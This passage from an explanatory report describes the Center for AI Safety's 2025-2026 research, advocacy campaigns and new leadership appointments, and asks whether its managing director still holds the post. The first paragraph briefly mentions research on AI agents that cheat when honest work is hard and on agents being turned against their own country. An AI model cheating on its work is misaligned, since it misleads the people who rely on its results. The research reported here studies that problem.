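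In 2025, CAIS's research moved further into national strategy and the character of AI systems. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states deter one another from reckless AI projects by being able to sabotage those projects. The *MASK Benchmark* measured honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. In 2026, CAIS published papers on whether models behave as though some experiences are good or bad for them, whether a rival could turn a country's AI agents against it, and how often agents cheat when honest work is hard.

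CAIS's advocacy also became broader and more confrontational. *CAIS Newsroom* lists three campaigns to involve online creators, musicians and Hollywood in AI safety, and a dashboard estimating the wages that workers in each US state have lost to AI. Another item, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, covers a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders who challenged that company's safety branding before its stock market listing. The special projects notice described this kind of work, but CAIS's summaries of the campaigns do not name Zhang.

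### New leaders in 2025 and 2026

CAIS had advertised for a chief operating officer to work with Hendrycks on strategic initiatives. It hired Josué Estrada, who had held the same post at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a large philanthropic organization. CAIS announced that Estrada would guide its strategy and operations and lead a new effort to raise money from foundations and individual donors. The announcement is undated, but it mentions *Superintelligence Strategy*, which came out in March 2025, and it was online by October.

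Four more appointments followed in June 2026. On June 2, CAIS made Devin Kim its first president. Kim had been an early employee of xAI, where he led work on the tools for training its Grok models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), he would strengthen its field-building and lead its research mission, organizational strategy and dealings with policymakers, national security officials and the AI community. The same day, CAIS set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington under Isaac Harris, a former naval officer, to help the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress understand and use advanced AI.

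On June 8, the Center for AI Safety (2026) named Rochelle Nadhiri head of public engagement to explain its research to people outside the technical community. Phil Lau, a former head of operations at Google, became vice president of operations on June 29, in charge of the center's core operations and program teams (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

These appointments overlap with the managing director's job, which CAIS had described in the special projects notice as helping to plan projects, set budgets and deal with problems. About a year later, Lau was overseeing the program teams and Kim was responsible for strategy and for strengthening field-building. Zhang may now report to one of them, or may have moved to narrower or different work. CAIS has not said publicly how the managing director fits into the new structure, or whether the post still exists. It is also unclear what became of Estrada's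 role, since Kim and Lau took on much of what CAIS had assigned to him and neither announcement mentions him.

Neither announcement mentions Zhang, but that is not evidence that he left, because CAIS wrote them to introduce new people and did not list the rest of its leadership. The announcement of Estrada's appointment didn't mention Zhang either, yet CAIS's website reportedly still listed him as managing director the following March.

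That report of March 16, 2026 is the latest dated evidence of his role. He was probably managing director then and may still be, but no source from after the June appointments confirms it. He also seems to have given no public interview or talk in 2026 that clarifies his role.
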